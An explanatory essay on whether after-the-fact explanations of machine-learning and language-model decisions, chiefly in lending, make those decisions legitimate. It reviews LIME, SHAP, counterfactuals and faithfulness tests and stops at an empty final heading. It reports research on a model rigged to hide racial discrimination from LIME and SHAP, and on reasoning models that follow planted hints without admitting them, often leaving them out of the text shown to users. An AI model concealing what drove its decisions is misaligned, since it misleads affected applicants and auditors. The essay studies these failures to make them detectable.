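# Can explanations make AI-assisted decisions legitimate when the stated reasons do not fully account for the model's output?

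## What do explanation, derivation and legitimacy mean?

Lenders, welfare offices, employers and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit, a job interview or bail. Such a model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past cases, and it is often too large for anyone to follow in full. The people affected often still get reasons, in a letter, a case file or a judgment. Those reasons may sound sensible, and may even be true, without fully accounting for the result. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether such decisions can be legitimate, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

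Sometimes the stated reasons fully account for a decision. Suppose a lender gives loan applicants 40 points for an income above 30,000, 25 for never having defaulted on a debt, and 15 for two years at one address. The lender approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant who earns 28,000 but meets the other two conditions gets 25 + 15 = 40 points, so the lender refuses her.

She can check all of this herself. If her payslip shows 31,000, she should have had 80 points and the lender made a mistake. She knows what would have to change for her to get the loan, and that the lender must also refuse anyone else with the same three answers. Real scorecards work much like this. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US bank regulator's manual on credit card lending, describes how lenders give points for things like income, length of employment and time at the current residence,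 add them up, and set the cut-off according to how much risk they want to take.

On the made-up card, the address points never change an outcome when the cut-off is 60. Someone with a good income and no past default already has 65 points without them, and anyone without a good income or with a past default gets at most 55 even with them. If the cut-off is lowered to 55, the address can decide the outcome for people who have a good income and a past default. So a list of items and points isn't the whole rule. Without knowing the cut-off, the applicant couldn't work out her result or tell which items could affect it.

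### Training, scores and thresholds

A lender could choose the points by hand, but they usually come from data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's 2023 textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three ways to automate decisions. Programmers can turn an existing written rule into software, fit a model to copy past human judgements, such as teachers' essay grades, or fit a model to predict an outcome the organisation cares about, such as repayment. When the aim is prediction, people debate which outcome to predict, and the data then determine how much each item counts. The only reason income is worth 40 points rather than 35 may be that 40 predicted repayment better.

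Training a model of this kind starts from a table of past borrowers. Each row records what the lender knew when the borrower applied and whether the borrower later repaid. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to bring its scores for those borrowers as close as possible to the actual outcomes. The same textbook's chapter on *Classification* gives a simple version, in which *x* is a borrower's details, *y* is the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for not) and *r(x)* is the model's score. The program searches for the *r* that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps, (*r(x)* − *y*)², over all the past borrowers.

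Ideally, the score for a new applicant would be the share of people exactly like her who repaid. But with more than a few items, there is usually no one exactly like her. Thirty yes-or-no questions allow over a billion combinations, so the model has to estimate her score from people who are only somewhat similar, and a complicated model can do this in ways that no one would have written down as a rule.

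A score is only a prediction. The user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, distinguishes predicting the chance of rain tomorrow from deciding whether to take an umbrella. A lender turns a prediction into a decision by setting a threshold, the score above which it approves a loan. If a bad loan and a missed good customer cost the same, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is a repayment probability of 1/2. If a bad loan costs five times as much, the threshold rises to 5/6, because a one-in-six chance of losing five has the same expected cost as a five-in-six chance of missing out on one. That ratio depends on the lender's costs and on what the lender is willing to count as a cost, not on anything in the applicant's file.

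### The letter that replaces the scorecard

The lender could instead use a model with thousands of interacting parameters, in which the effect of one item depends on the others. A low income might count heavily against someone who moved house last month and hardly at all against someone who didn't. With this model, the lender refuses the same applicant and sends her a letter giving two reasons, "income" and "length of credit history".

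She can no longer check the result. She doesn't know how low an income is too low, or whether a longer history would have made up for it. She also can't infer that the lender treats similar applicants the same way. Suppose two applicants each earn 28,000 and have four years of credit history. The lender might refuse one and approve the other because of a third item, or a combination of items, without putting anything false in the letter. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) give two typical forms for such explanations: that Mr Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal, or that he would have received the loan with 10,000 euros more. The second is more useful to Mr Smith, but it gives only one point at which his own result would have changed, and his neighbour can't work out her result from it.

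An output is *derivable* when it follows from the stated reasons and a stated rule, and would also follow in any other case with the same reasons. The stated reasons are the account given to the person affected, an official or a court, regardless of who or what wrote it. The scorecard refusal is derivable, unlike the refusal in the letter.

Given every input and parameter, a computer will still normally reproduce the model's score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that people can inspect the operations inside a deep neural network, but there are too many to survey, and a single operation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a consideration. The output can't be derived from the stated reasons because they contain so much less than the computation. Secrecy can have the same effect. If a lender kept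 its three-item scorecard private and wrote only "income" on the refusal, the applicant couldn't derive the decision either. The details of the FICO score, the best-known American credit score, are mostly confidential, according to the FDIC. A lender can fix secrecy by publishing its scorecard, but publishing a model's several thousand parameters would do very little for the applicant.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines explaining as communicating information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding of the thing explained. Merely feeling that one understands is not enough, and what counts as understanding depends on what the audience is trying to do. An engineer looking for a bug and a rejected applicant deciding whether to appeal need different information, and giving "income" as the reason may not be enough for either.

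Three links connect the model's computation to a refusal that the applicant has reason to accept. The first is between the computation and the stated reasons, the second is between the model's output and the official decision, and the third is between that decision and its acceptability. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

### From the computation to the stated reasons

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. It is *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized natural language processing researchers for repeatedly conflating the two, which they considered dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's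 real reasoning. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

"Income" is about as plausible a reason as a lender can give. A reader who finds it convincing is relying on common knowledge about lending and has learned nothing about this model. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and say that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since anyone who could see that it was would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

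Showing that people work better with the explanations doesn't establish that the explanations are accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

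An explanation can be faithful to the model without being enough to derive the decision, and the reverse is also possible. "Your income lowered your score more than anything else" might be true of the big model, but the refusal wouldn't follow from it. Now suppose the model marked the applicant down for her postcode, but the lender's letter cites its published rule against lending to anyone who earns under 30,000. If the lender applies that rule to everybody, the refusal follows from the letter, even though the letter is false as an account of what affected the model's output.

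Even with the scorecard, there is some room to disagree about what a faithful report would be. Because the address points never change an outcome, the rule "income above 30,000 and no default" gives the same approvals and refusals as the full card. The rule fully accounts for the decisions but not for the scores. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, much of the research on testing explanations assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They describe this assumption without defending it, and it seems doubtful here because the rule and the full card reach the same decisions differently.

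They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is possible. An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and which kinds of case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. Measuring the degree of faithfulness is still hard. Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts validating those proxies as an open problem. Derivability is more clear-cut, because a result either follows from the given reasons and rule or it doesn't.

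### From the output to the decision

Sometimes the threshold is the whole decision procedure, and the score leads to a refusal without anyone looking at it. Often, though, a person decides after seeing the score. A judge may read a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American bail hearings, alongside the rest of the file, and a loan officer can override a scorecard. The official decision then depends on other things besides the model's output, so "why did the model give this score?" is a different question from "why did the judge refuse bail?". Even an excellent answer to the first may not answer the second. Buijsman thinks the explanation of the decision is the one that ultimately matters, and that people can sometimes give it without examining how the model works. Whether they can depends a good deal on how much of the deciding they did themselves.

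### From the decision to its acceptability

*Normative legitimacy* is the moral or legal standing to make a decision of this kind, by this procedure, about this person. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decision-maker has that standing. The belief-based notion goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts his view that a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. In the normative sense, power is legitimate when it meets some standard of acceptability.

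Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writing about automated decisions conflates perceived and actual legitimacy. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more such mismatches with software, because computation seems objective and people stop questioning systems they deal with every day. People's beliefs still matter to actual legitimacy, however. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. On this view, legitimacy is tied to what people think, but a poll can't settle it. A well-written refusal letter could easily raise a lender's perceived legitimacy without changing its actual legitimacy.

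Normative legitimacy raises questions about what is decided, how, and by whom. Lazar says power should be used for the right ends, in the right way, by people with a right to it. For the loan, the "what" question is whether turning away likely defaulters is an acceptable aim. The "how" question includes whether the rules are known in advance, whether like cases are treated alike, and whether applicants can see and answer the reasons for an adverse decision. The "who" question is why this lender, or the company that sold it the model, gets to decide. The terms are easy to confuse because Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the "how" question and "authority" for the "who" question, while Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as chiefly a matter of who decides.

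Accuracy is a separate property: the probability that a prediction turns out to be right. A model can be highly accurate without being useful. For example, a model that predicts no fatal car crash for anyone will almost never be wrong. Even useful accuracy doesn't obviously give anyone standing to decide for others. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a person who would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does, but still has no right to take it over. The example won't persuade everyone, because some philosophers think that using power well enough makes it legitimate.

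Fairness is also distinct from legitimacy. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. Conversely, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that equalising a face-recognition system's error rates across racial groups does not answer someone who objects to its use for oppression. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) now doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal much about what happens to people in the real world.

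A faithful explanation may not expose an unfair model, because faithfulness and fairness can change separately. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) compares a language model trained on 9,000 European Court of Human Rights cases with and without a method meant to reduce stereotyping. The method did not change the disparities between groups, but it made the explanations less faithful in all five training runs, meaning that the words they ranked highest were worse at reproducing the prediction by themselves. This is one method on one set of cases, and the method failed at its main purpose, so the result doesn't show that fairness and faithfulness are unrelated in general. But an auditor who saw the explanations change could not have concluded anything about fairness from that.

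A *justification* consists of reasons that show a decision to be right or permissible, whether or not they produced it. Buijsman notes that someone can be justified in believing a reliable score and still need a further argument for acting on it. Derivability doesn't supply that argument. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a coach who consistently picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. If the coach announces the rule, every runner can derive the result and the stated reason is the real one, but it's still a ridiculous way to pick a team.

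It is less clear whether the lender's new model needs fresh authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that lenders may already have the standing to set the conditions of a loan. They think the question reopens when automation brings in a new party or changes someone's power, as when an outside supplier makes choices the institution used to make. A lender that replaced its own scorecard with a bought-in model might then have to answer the "who" question again, even if every applicant got the same result as before.

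## How far can an after-the-fact explanation depart from the model?

A lender whose model has thousands of parameters can still send a refusal letter that lists reasons. After the decision, the lender runs a second program that feeds the model altered versions of the application, records how the output changes, and reduces the results to a few reasons, called a *post-hoc explanation*. Because the program doesn't examine the model's internal workings, it works with almost any model, but everything it reports comes from the alterations it tried.

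Some of these programs produce a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. Others produce a *counterfactual explanation*, which names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced an attribution method called LIME. One of their examples is a model that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain why the model put a post under atheism, LIME makes many copies of the post with words randomly deleted and gets the model's score for each copy. It weights each copy by exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and *σ* controls how fast the weight shrinks with distance. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and errors on copies closer to the original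 count for more. The formula may use only a few words, and those words and their amounts are the explanation.

With 5,000 altered copies, the method could explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. But Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's score bends sharply even close to the original case, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the result to the user. An explanation can also fail because the items it can list are too limited. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of important patches will explain the label, because the tone isn't in any particular patch.

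### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It starts from the model's average output and adds the applicant's details one at a time, noting how much each one changes the expected output. Because the size of each change can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The share of feature *i* is

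φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. The term *v(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a model approves an applicant (output 1) only if two yes/no conditions both hold, and refuses everyone else (output 0). Each condition is true for half the population, independently of the other. For an applicant who meets both:

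- With nothing known, the expected output is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is the baseline.
- With either condition known to hold, it is 1/2.
- With both known to hold, it is 1.

If the first condition comes first in the order, it adds 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. If it comes second, it adds 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The average is 3/8, and by symmetry the second condition also gets 3/8. Adding both to the starting value of 1/4 gives 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1, which is the model's output.

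Yet the model would have refused the applicant if she had met only one condition. Someone who subtracted 3/8 from 1 would expect her to score 5/8 in that case, but the model gives her 0. Although the arithmetic is right, a feature's share of the credit doesn't predict what happens when that feature changes.

Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only method of its kind with three attractive properties: the baseline and the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to make that feature matter more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem takes *v(S)* as given and that there are several ways to define it, so the theorem does not establish a single correct way to divide the credit.

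Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, divides credit for a model's output among the features it was given. This requires estimating the output when only some features are known, which they define as the average output among people who share those features. To make the calculation easier, they also offer an approximation that draws the unknown features from the whole population, as if the features were independent. Suppose that two conditions always occur together and that a model uses only the first. Under the original definition, the two conditions share the credit equally, since learning either one reveals the output. Under the approximation, the first gets all the credit. If the second condition were membership of an ethnic group, an auditor could find that it mattered or that it didn't, depending on a setting in the software.

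The explanation also depends on the population with which the applicant is compared. For the model that requires both conditions, suppose the lender compares the applicant only with people who already meet the first. The baseline rises to 1/2, the first condition's share drops to 0, and the second gets 1/2, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two population groups, in which changing the reference group moves almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

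### The nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. To compute one, a program looks for the smallest change to the applicant's details that would produce a different decision. It needs a measure of distance, so someone has to choose how many euros of income count as much as a year of credit history. The program usually searches by trial and error, and it may return a change that is fairly small but not the smallest.

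An explanation can be true without showing which rule the model uses. Suppose Model A approves loans for incomes of 30,000 or more, while Model B approves them for incomes from 30,000 to 31,000 and above 40,000. An applicant who earns 28,000 gets the same letter under either model, stating that she would have received the loan with an income of 30,000.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
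| 28,000 | refuses | refuses |
| 30,000 | approves | approves |
| 32,000 | approves | refuses |
| 41,000 | approves | approves |

She gets a raise to 32,000 and applies again. Model A approves her and Model B refuses her, even though she now earns more than the 30,000 stated in the letter. Since 30,000 was the closest income with a different result, she could infer that the model refuses everyone between 26,000 and 30,000, but nothing about incomes above that. If the program hadn't found the closest alternative, she wouldn't know about the incomes in between either.

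SHAP wouldn't help her here. Income is the only input, so SHAP attributes to it the entire gap between her result and the average. Her explanation would therefore be the same for both models whenever they approve the same share of applicants.

### What an explanation can rule out

Model B is a strange rule for a lender to use, so the problem might be confined to strange rules. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a general answer for models that work on tables of data. The analysis starts by expressing everything the applicant knows about the model as a class of functions that it might be. For example, she might know that it is a decision tree, which sorts people by a sequence of yes/no questions about their details.

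A person who hears the decision can discard every function in the class that would have given her a different output. The explanation lets her also discard every function that doesn't fit it. The explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that, for a random sample of other people, it rules out at least one pattern of results that the decision alone left possible. It is uninformative if, for practically any sample of any size, it rules out none of those patterns.

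This requirement is easy to meet, because pinning down the model's behaviour in one tiny region is enough, as long as a random person could fall into that region. The table gives the main theorems. A gradient is the slope of the score at the applicant's exact details. An anchor is a simple rule, such as "income below 30,000", together with the share of people who fit the rule and get the same decision as the applicant.

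| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the applicant knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even with a cap on its slope | the slope is capped and can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a certain maximum depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the tree has a maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
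| Counterfactual, perhaps not the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a maximum depth, or the score changes at a limited rate and the letter gives the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | none of these classes | no further restriction needed |

The SHAP result is the most surprising, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour on the whole population. Günther and colleagues study the version that treats unknown features as independent. An applicant's SHAP values then depend only on the model's average output and on its output for combinations that match her exactly in at least one feature. When the features are continuous numbers, other people almost never match her exactly in any feature. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of those people and give them any result without changing her explanation. A tree with at most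 *K* questions in a row has no more than 2^*K* boxes, so with enough people it cannot give each one a separate box.

The same holds even for a model that simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature. SHAP recovers those contributions exactly (relative to their averages), but if each one can change without limit between nearby values, someone who knows what an income of 28,000 contributes still knows nothing about what 28,001 contributes. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative in these cases, provided that, for anchors, the rules don't overlap.

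These theorems concern what an applicant can conclude with certainty. She could reasonably think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce a tree with tiny boxes around particular people, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning for future work. In practice, an explanation alone isn't enough, and a lender could improve it by also disclosing how complicated the model is or how stable its decisions are near the applicant. Every real tree has a maximum depth, for example, but the applicant can't use that limit unless someone tells her what it is.

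Günther and colleagues say that being informative is necessary for an explanation but "by no means sufficient". The closest counterfactual at 30,000 is informative because it rules out approvals just below that figure, but it doesn't show what happens at 32,000.

### Different methods, different reasons

Researchers had noticed well before these theorems that explanation methods can disagree in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it.

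Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, they ranked the seven inputs by importance under each method. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. In news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. But when LIME and SHAP both worked with the same patches of an image, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. On the tabular data, disagreement was similar or worse for the neural network than for a simpler model, which is consistent with what Günther and colleagues later proved.

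In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Bordt and colleagues found similar problems with counterfactuals. On a German dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, a typical complex model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They also trained two kinds of model on this data. For an applicant about whom both made the same decision, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals worked for the other. On medical data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

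Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the explanations is false. For the applicant who met both conditions, SHAP gives each condition 3/8, whereas removing either one lowers the output by 1. Both numbers are right, because the first divides up the difference from the average applicant and the second measures the effect of a single change. Bordt and colleagues conclude that for a complicated model there is generally no unique "true" reason for these methods to find. That conclusion is stronger than the disagreement alone supports, but the applicant still can't tell from a letter citing "mainly your income" which of these quantities the lender measured.

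*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that explanation methods agree more about it, and letting the developer adjust how much they disagree. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but explanations that agree can still be unfaithful to the model, since two methods can leave out the same thing.

### Hiding race from the explanation

Besides choosing a convenient explanation method, a dishonest lender can manipulate its results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that both methods test a model on artificial cases. Changing some of an applicant's details at random often produces a case that looks unlike any real person, and a program can learn to detect such cases.

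Slack and colleagues built a model that combines two classifiers. When a case looks real, the model uses a discriminatory classifier that relies only on race or gender. When a case looks artificial, it uses a harmless classifier that relies on a feature unrelated to race or gender. The first classifier therefore handles real people, while LIME and SHAP mostly query the second.

The tests used data on 6,172 Florida defendants, crime rates in 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. When the harmless classifier used one feature, the attack made LIME rank that feature first, ahead of race, for every test case in the defendant and crime data. In the loan data, the attack made LIME rank the feature first, ahead of gender, for 91% of applicants. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards.

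SHAP was somewhat harder to fool than LIME. The attack displaced race or gender from first place in 84% of the defendant cases, 85% of the loan cases, and all of the crime cases. With two harmless features instead of one, it succeeded in only 67% of the defendant cases and 71% of the crime cases. The disguised model also didn't always discriminate as intended. It matched the original discriminatory decisions in 91% of the defendant cases, 80% of the loan cases, and 75% of the crime cases. In the attack on LIME, it matched them in every case on all three datasets.

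Researchers have since tried to foil this attack, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). Günther and colleagues cite later work on building models that always come with harmless-looking explanations, and on how hard such explanations are to audit afterwards.

Someone who could read the lender's code might well catch a trick like this. According to Bordt and colleagues, the ordinary choices are harder to police. A lender can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison population, and even which of several equally accurate models to use, and can defend each choice without lying. Bordt and colleagues add that an outside examiner who can submit cases to the model would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly for discrimination.

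### Why the tests of faithfulness disagree

There are many tests of how faithful an explanation is to the model, but no agreed standard. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

One common test of an explanation is to remove the features it names and see whether the score falls. Another is to keep only those features and see whether the score holds up. Suppose the explanation names only the first of the two conditions. If the model requires both, removing the first condition turns approval into refusal, so the explanation passes the removal test. Keeping only that condition also produces a refusal, so it fails the other test. If the model approves anyone who meets at least one condition, the explanation fails the removal test, because the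 second condition is still enough for approval, but passes the other test.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case with four features and three explanations that give the features different amounts of credit. The model's score is 20 with all four features present. They add a third test, which compares each feature's credit with how much the score falls when only that feature is removed.

| Top two features | Squared error in predicting single changes (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost without the top two (higher is better) |
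|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one test, and measurement error isn't the cause because the example is small enough to calculate exactly. Shanklin and colleagues trace the differences among eight published criteria to which altered cases each criterion uses, what it counts as a good result for each case, and how it combines the results. In their view, an explanation is faithful if it makes a correct claim about the model, but a bare list of features doesn't specify the claim. The list could mean that these features were necessary, that they were enough, or that they had the largest effects.

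They argue that the purpose of the explanation should settle the matter. In their lending example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments separately add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, she would have no particular reason to check it.

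Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this letter but make others worse. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for such cases. They propose that whoever evaluates an explanation should state and defend the choice of test. That seems right, though it gives the applicant little protection if the lender makes that choice alone.

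### The case for imperfect explanations

These methods are still useful to the people who build models. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues explained with LIME had an accuracy of 94% on posts it hadn't seen. The explanation showed that it was relying on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, and the problem wasn't visible from its accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that people without expertise could use LIME to pick the better of two classifiers, and to improve a bad one by choosing words for it to ignore.

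The explanation could help without being complete or unique, because it gave the developers something to look for that they could confirm by counting words. If the lead had been false, they would have lost an afternoon. Bordt and colleagues accept this use because developers who debug their own model have no reason to deceive themselves. Günther and colleagues likewise consider post-hoc explanations a useful heuristic for finding errors in code and exploring data.

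Even then, the errors are in the model, and an explanation of the model is weak evidence about anything else. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this would remain true if the model predicted perfectly and the explanation were perfectly faithful, because neither would show that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. A lender might learn from a faithful explanation that its model marks people down for moving house, but it would have to study borrowers to find out whether moving house makes them less likely to repay.

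## Do language models decide for the reasons they write down?

A lender could also give the whole application to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The same model would then make the decision and write the explanation, so the lender would not need a second program like LIME or SHAP.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The model generates both a decision, such as "refused", and the stated reason, such as "because the applicant's income is too low", in this way. Nothing in the process checks the stated reason against what actually produced the decision.

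Written reasons can affect a model's decision only if the model writes them first. Many models write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. The model then computes its answer from the application and the reasoning together. The reasoning may still have no effect, because the model can respond to the application directly. If the lender asks for reasons only after the decision, they are a post-hoc explanation written by the model that made the decision. They could still be accurate, but their timing is no evidence of that.

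*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations language models give for their answers, lists several ways these explanations can be coherent but misleading, including a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It adds that the same model can give a different answer and explanation when asked the same question again, so a single run is weak evidence of whether the model decided for the reasons it stated.

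### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer by adding a hint to the question. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with an added line saying that a professor favours a particular answer. In 200 cases, the model switches to the professor's answer. Its written reasoning mentions the professor's opinion in 50 of those 200 cases, or 25%.

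In the other 150 cases, someone who read only the reasoning wouldn't know what had changed the answer. That would be a serious omission if the hint were an applicant's religion. The 25% rate excludes the 800 answers that didn't switch, and the test doesn't check whether the rest of the reasoning was accurate in any of the 200 that did, so the rate doesn't show that only a quarter of the model's reasoning is faithful. Some answers may also have switched by chance. If 20 of the 150 would have changed to the professor's answer anyway, it was accurate to leave the professor out of the reasoning in those cases, and the rate is really 50/180, or 28%.

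The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added cues such as an expert's suggested answer to their questions and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Using six kinds of hint, they found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

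Young then tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 exam questions, many at graduate level, and 41,832 runs. How often a model mentioned a hint that had swayed it ranged from 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 53.9% for a professor's opinion but only 35.5% for an earlier answer attributed to the model.

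### Who decides what counts as a mention?

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. The two tests used different prompts, different versions of the model, and different methods of judging whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint. Because there are thousands of cases, researchers use another program to make that judgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three such programs to the same 10,276 switched answers. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then used a panel of three language models to judge whatever it had missed. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

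| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when the panel judges and seventh when Claude does. Most of the disagreement concerns hints that appeal to a person or to an earlier answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the panel found an acknowledgement that Claude didn't in 883 cases, while Claude found one that the panel didn't in only 2. For instance, a model might note that a professor favours B, set that aside, and then argue for B on seemingly independent grounds. Its reasoning mentions the professor, but a reader would think the professor's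 opinion had made no difference.

Young doesn't say which program is right. The stricter standard seems better for a refused applicant, because if the reasoning mentions her religion in passing and then bases the refusal on her income, she wouldn't know that her religion had affected the decision.

She might not see the chain of thought anyway. Reasoning models write it first, then write a separate, shorter text for the user. In a third study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The keywords appeared in the chain of thought but not in the user's text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the user's text in 0.5%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times, and none of its final texts contained a keyword. The real gap is probably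 smaller than these figures suggest, because the keywords include ordinary words like "source" and "pattern", which are likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. Still, if a lender sends her only the final text, she gets the less informative of the two.

### Deleting the reasoning

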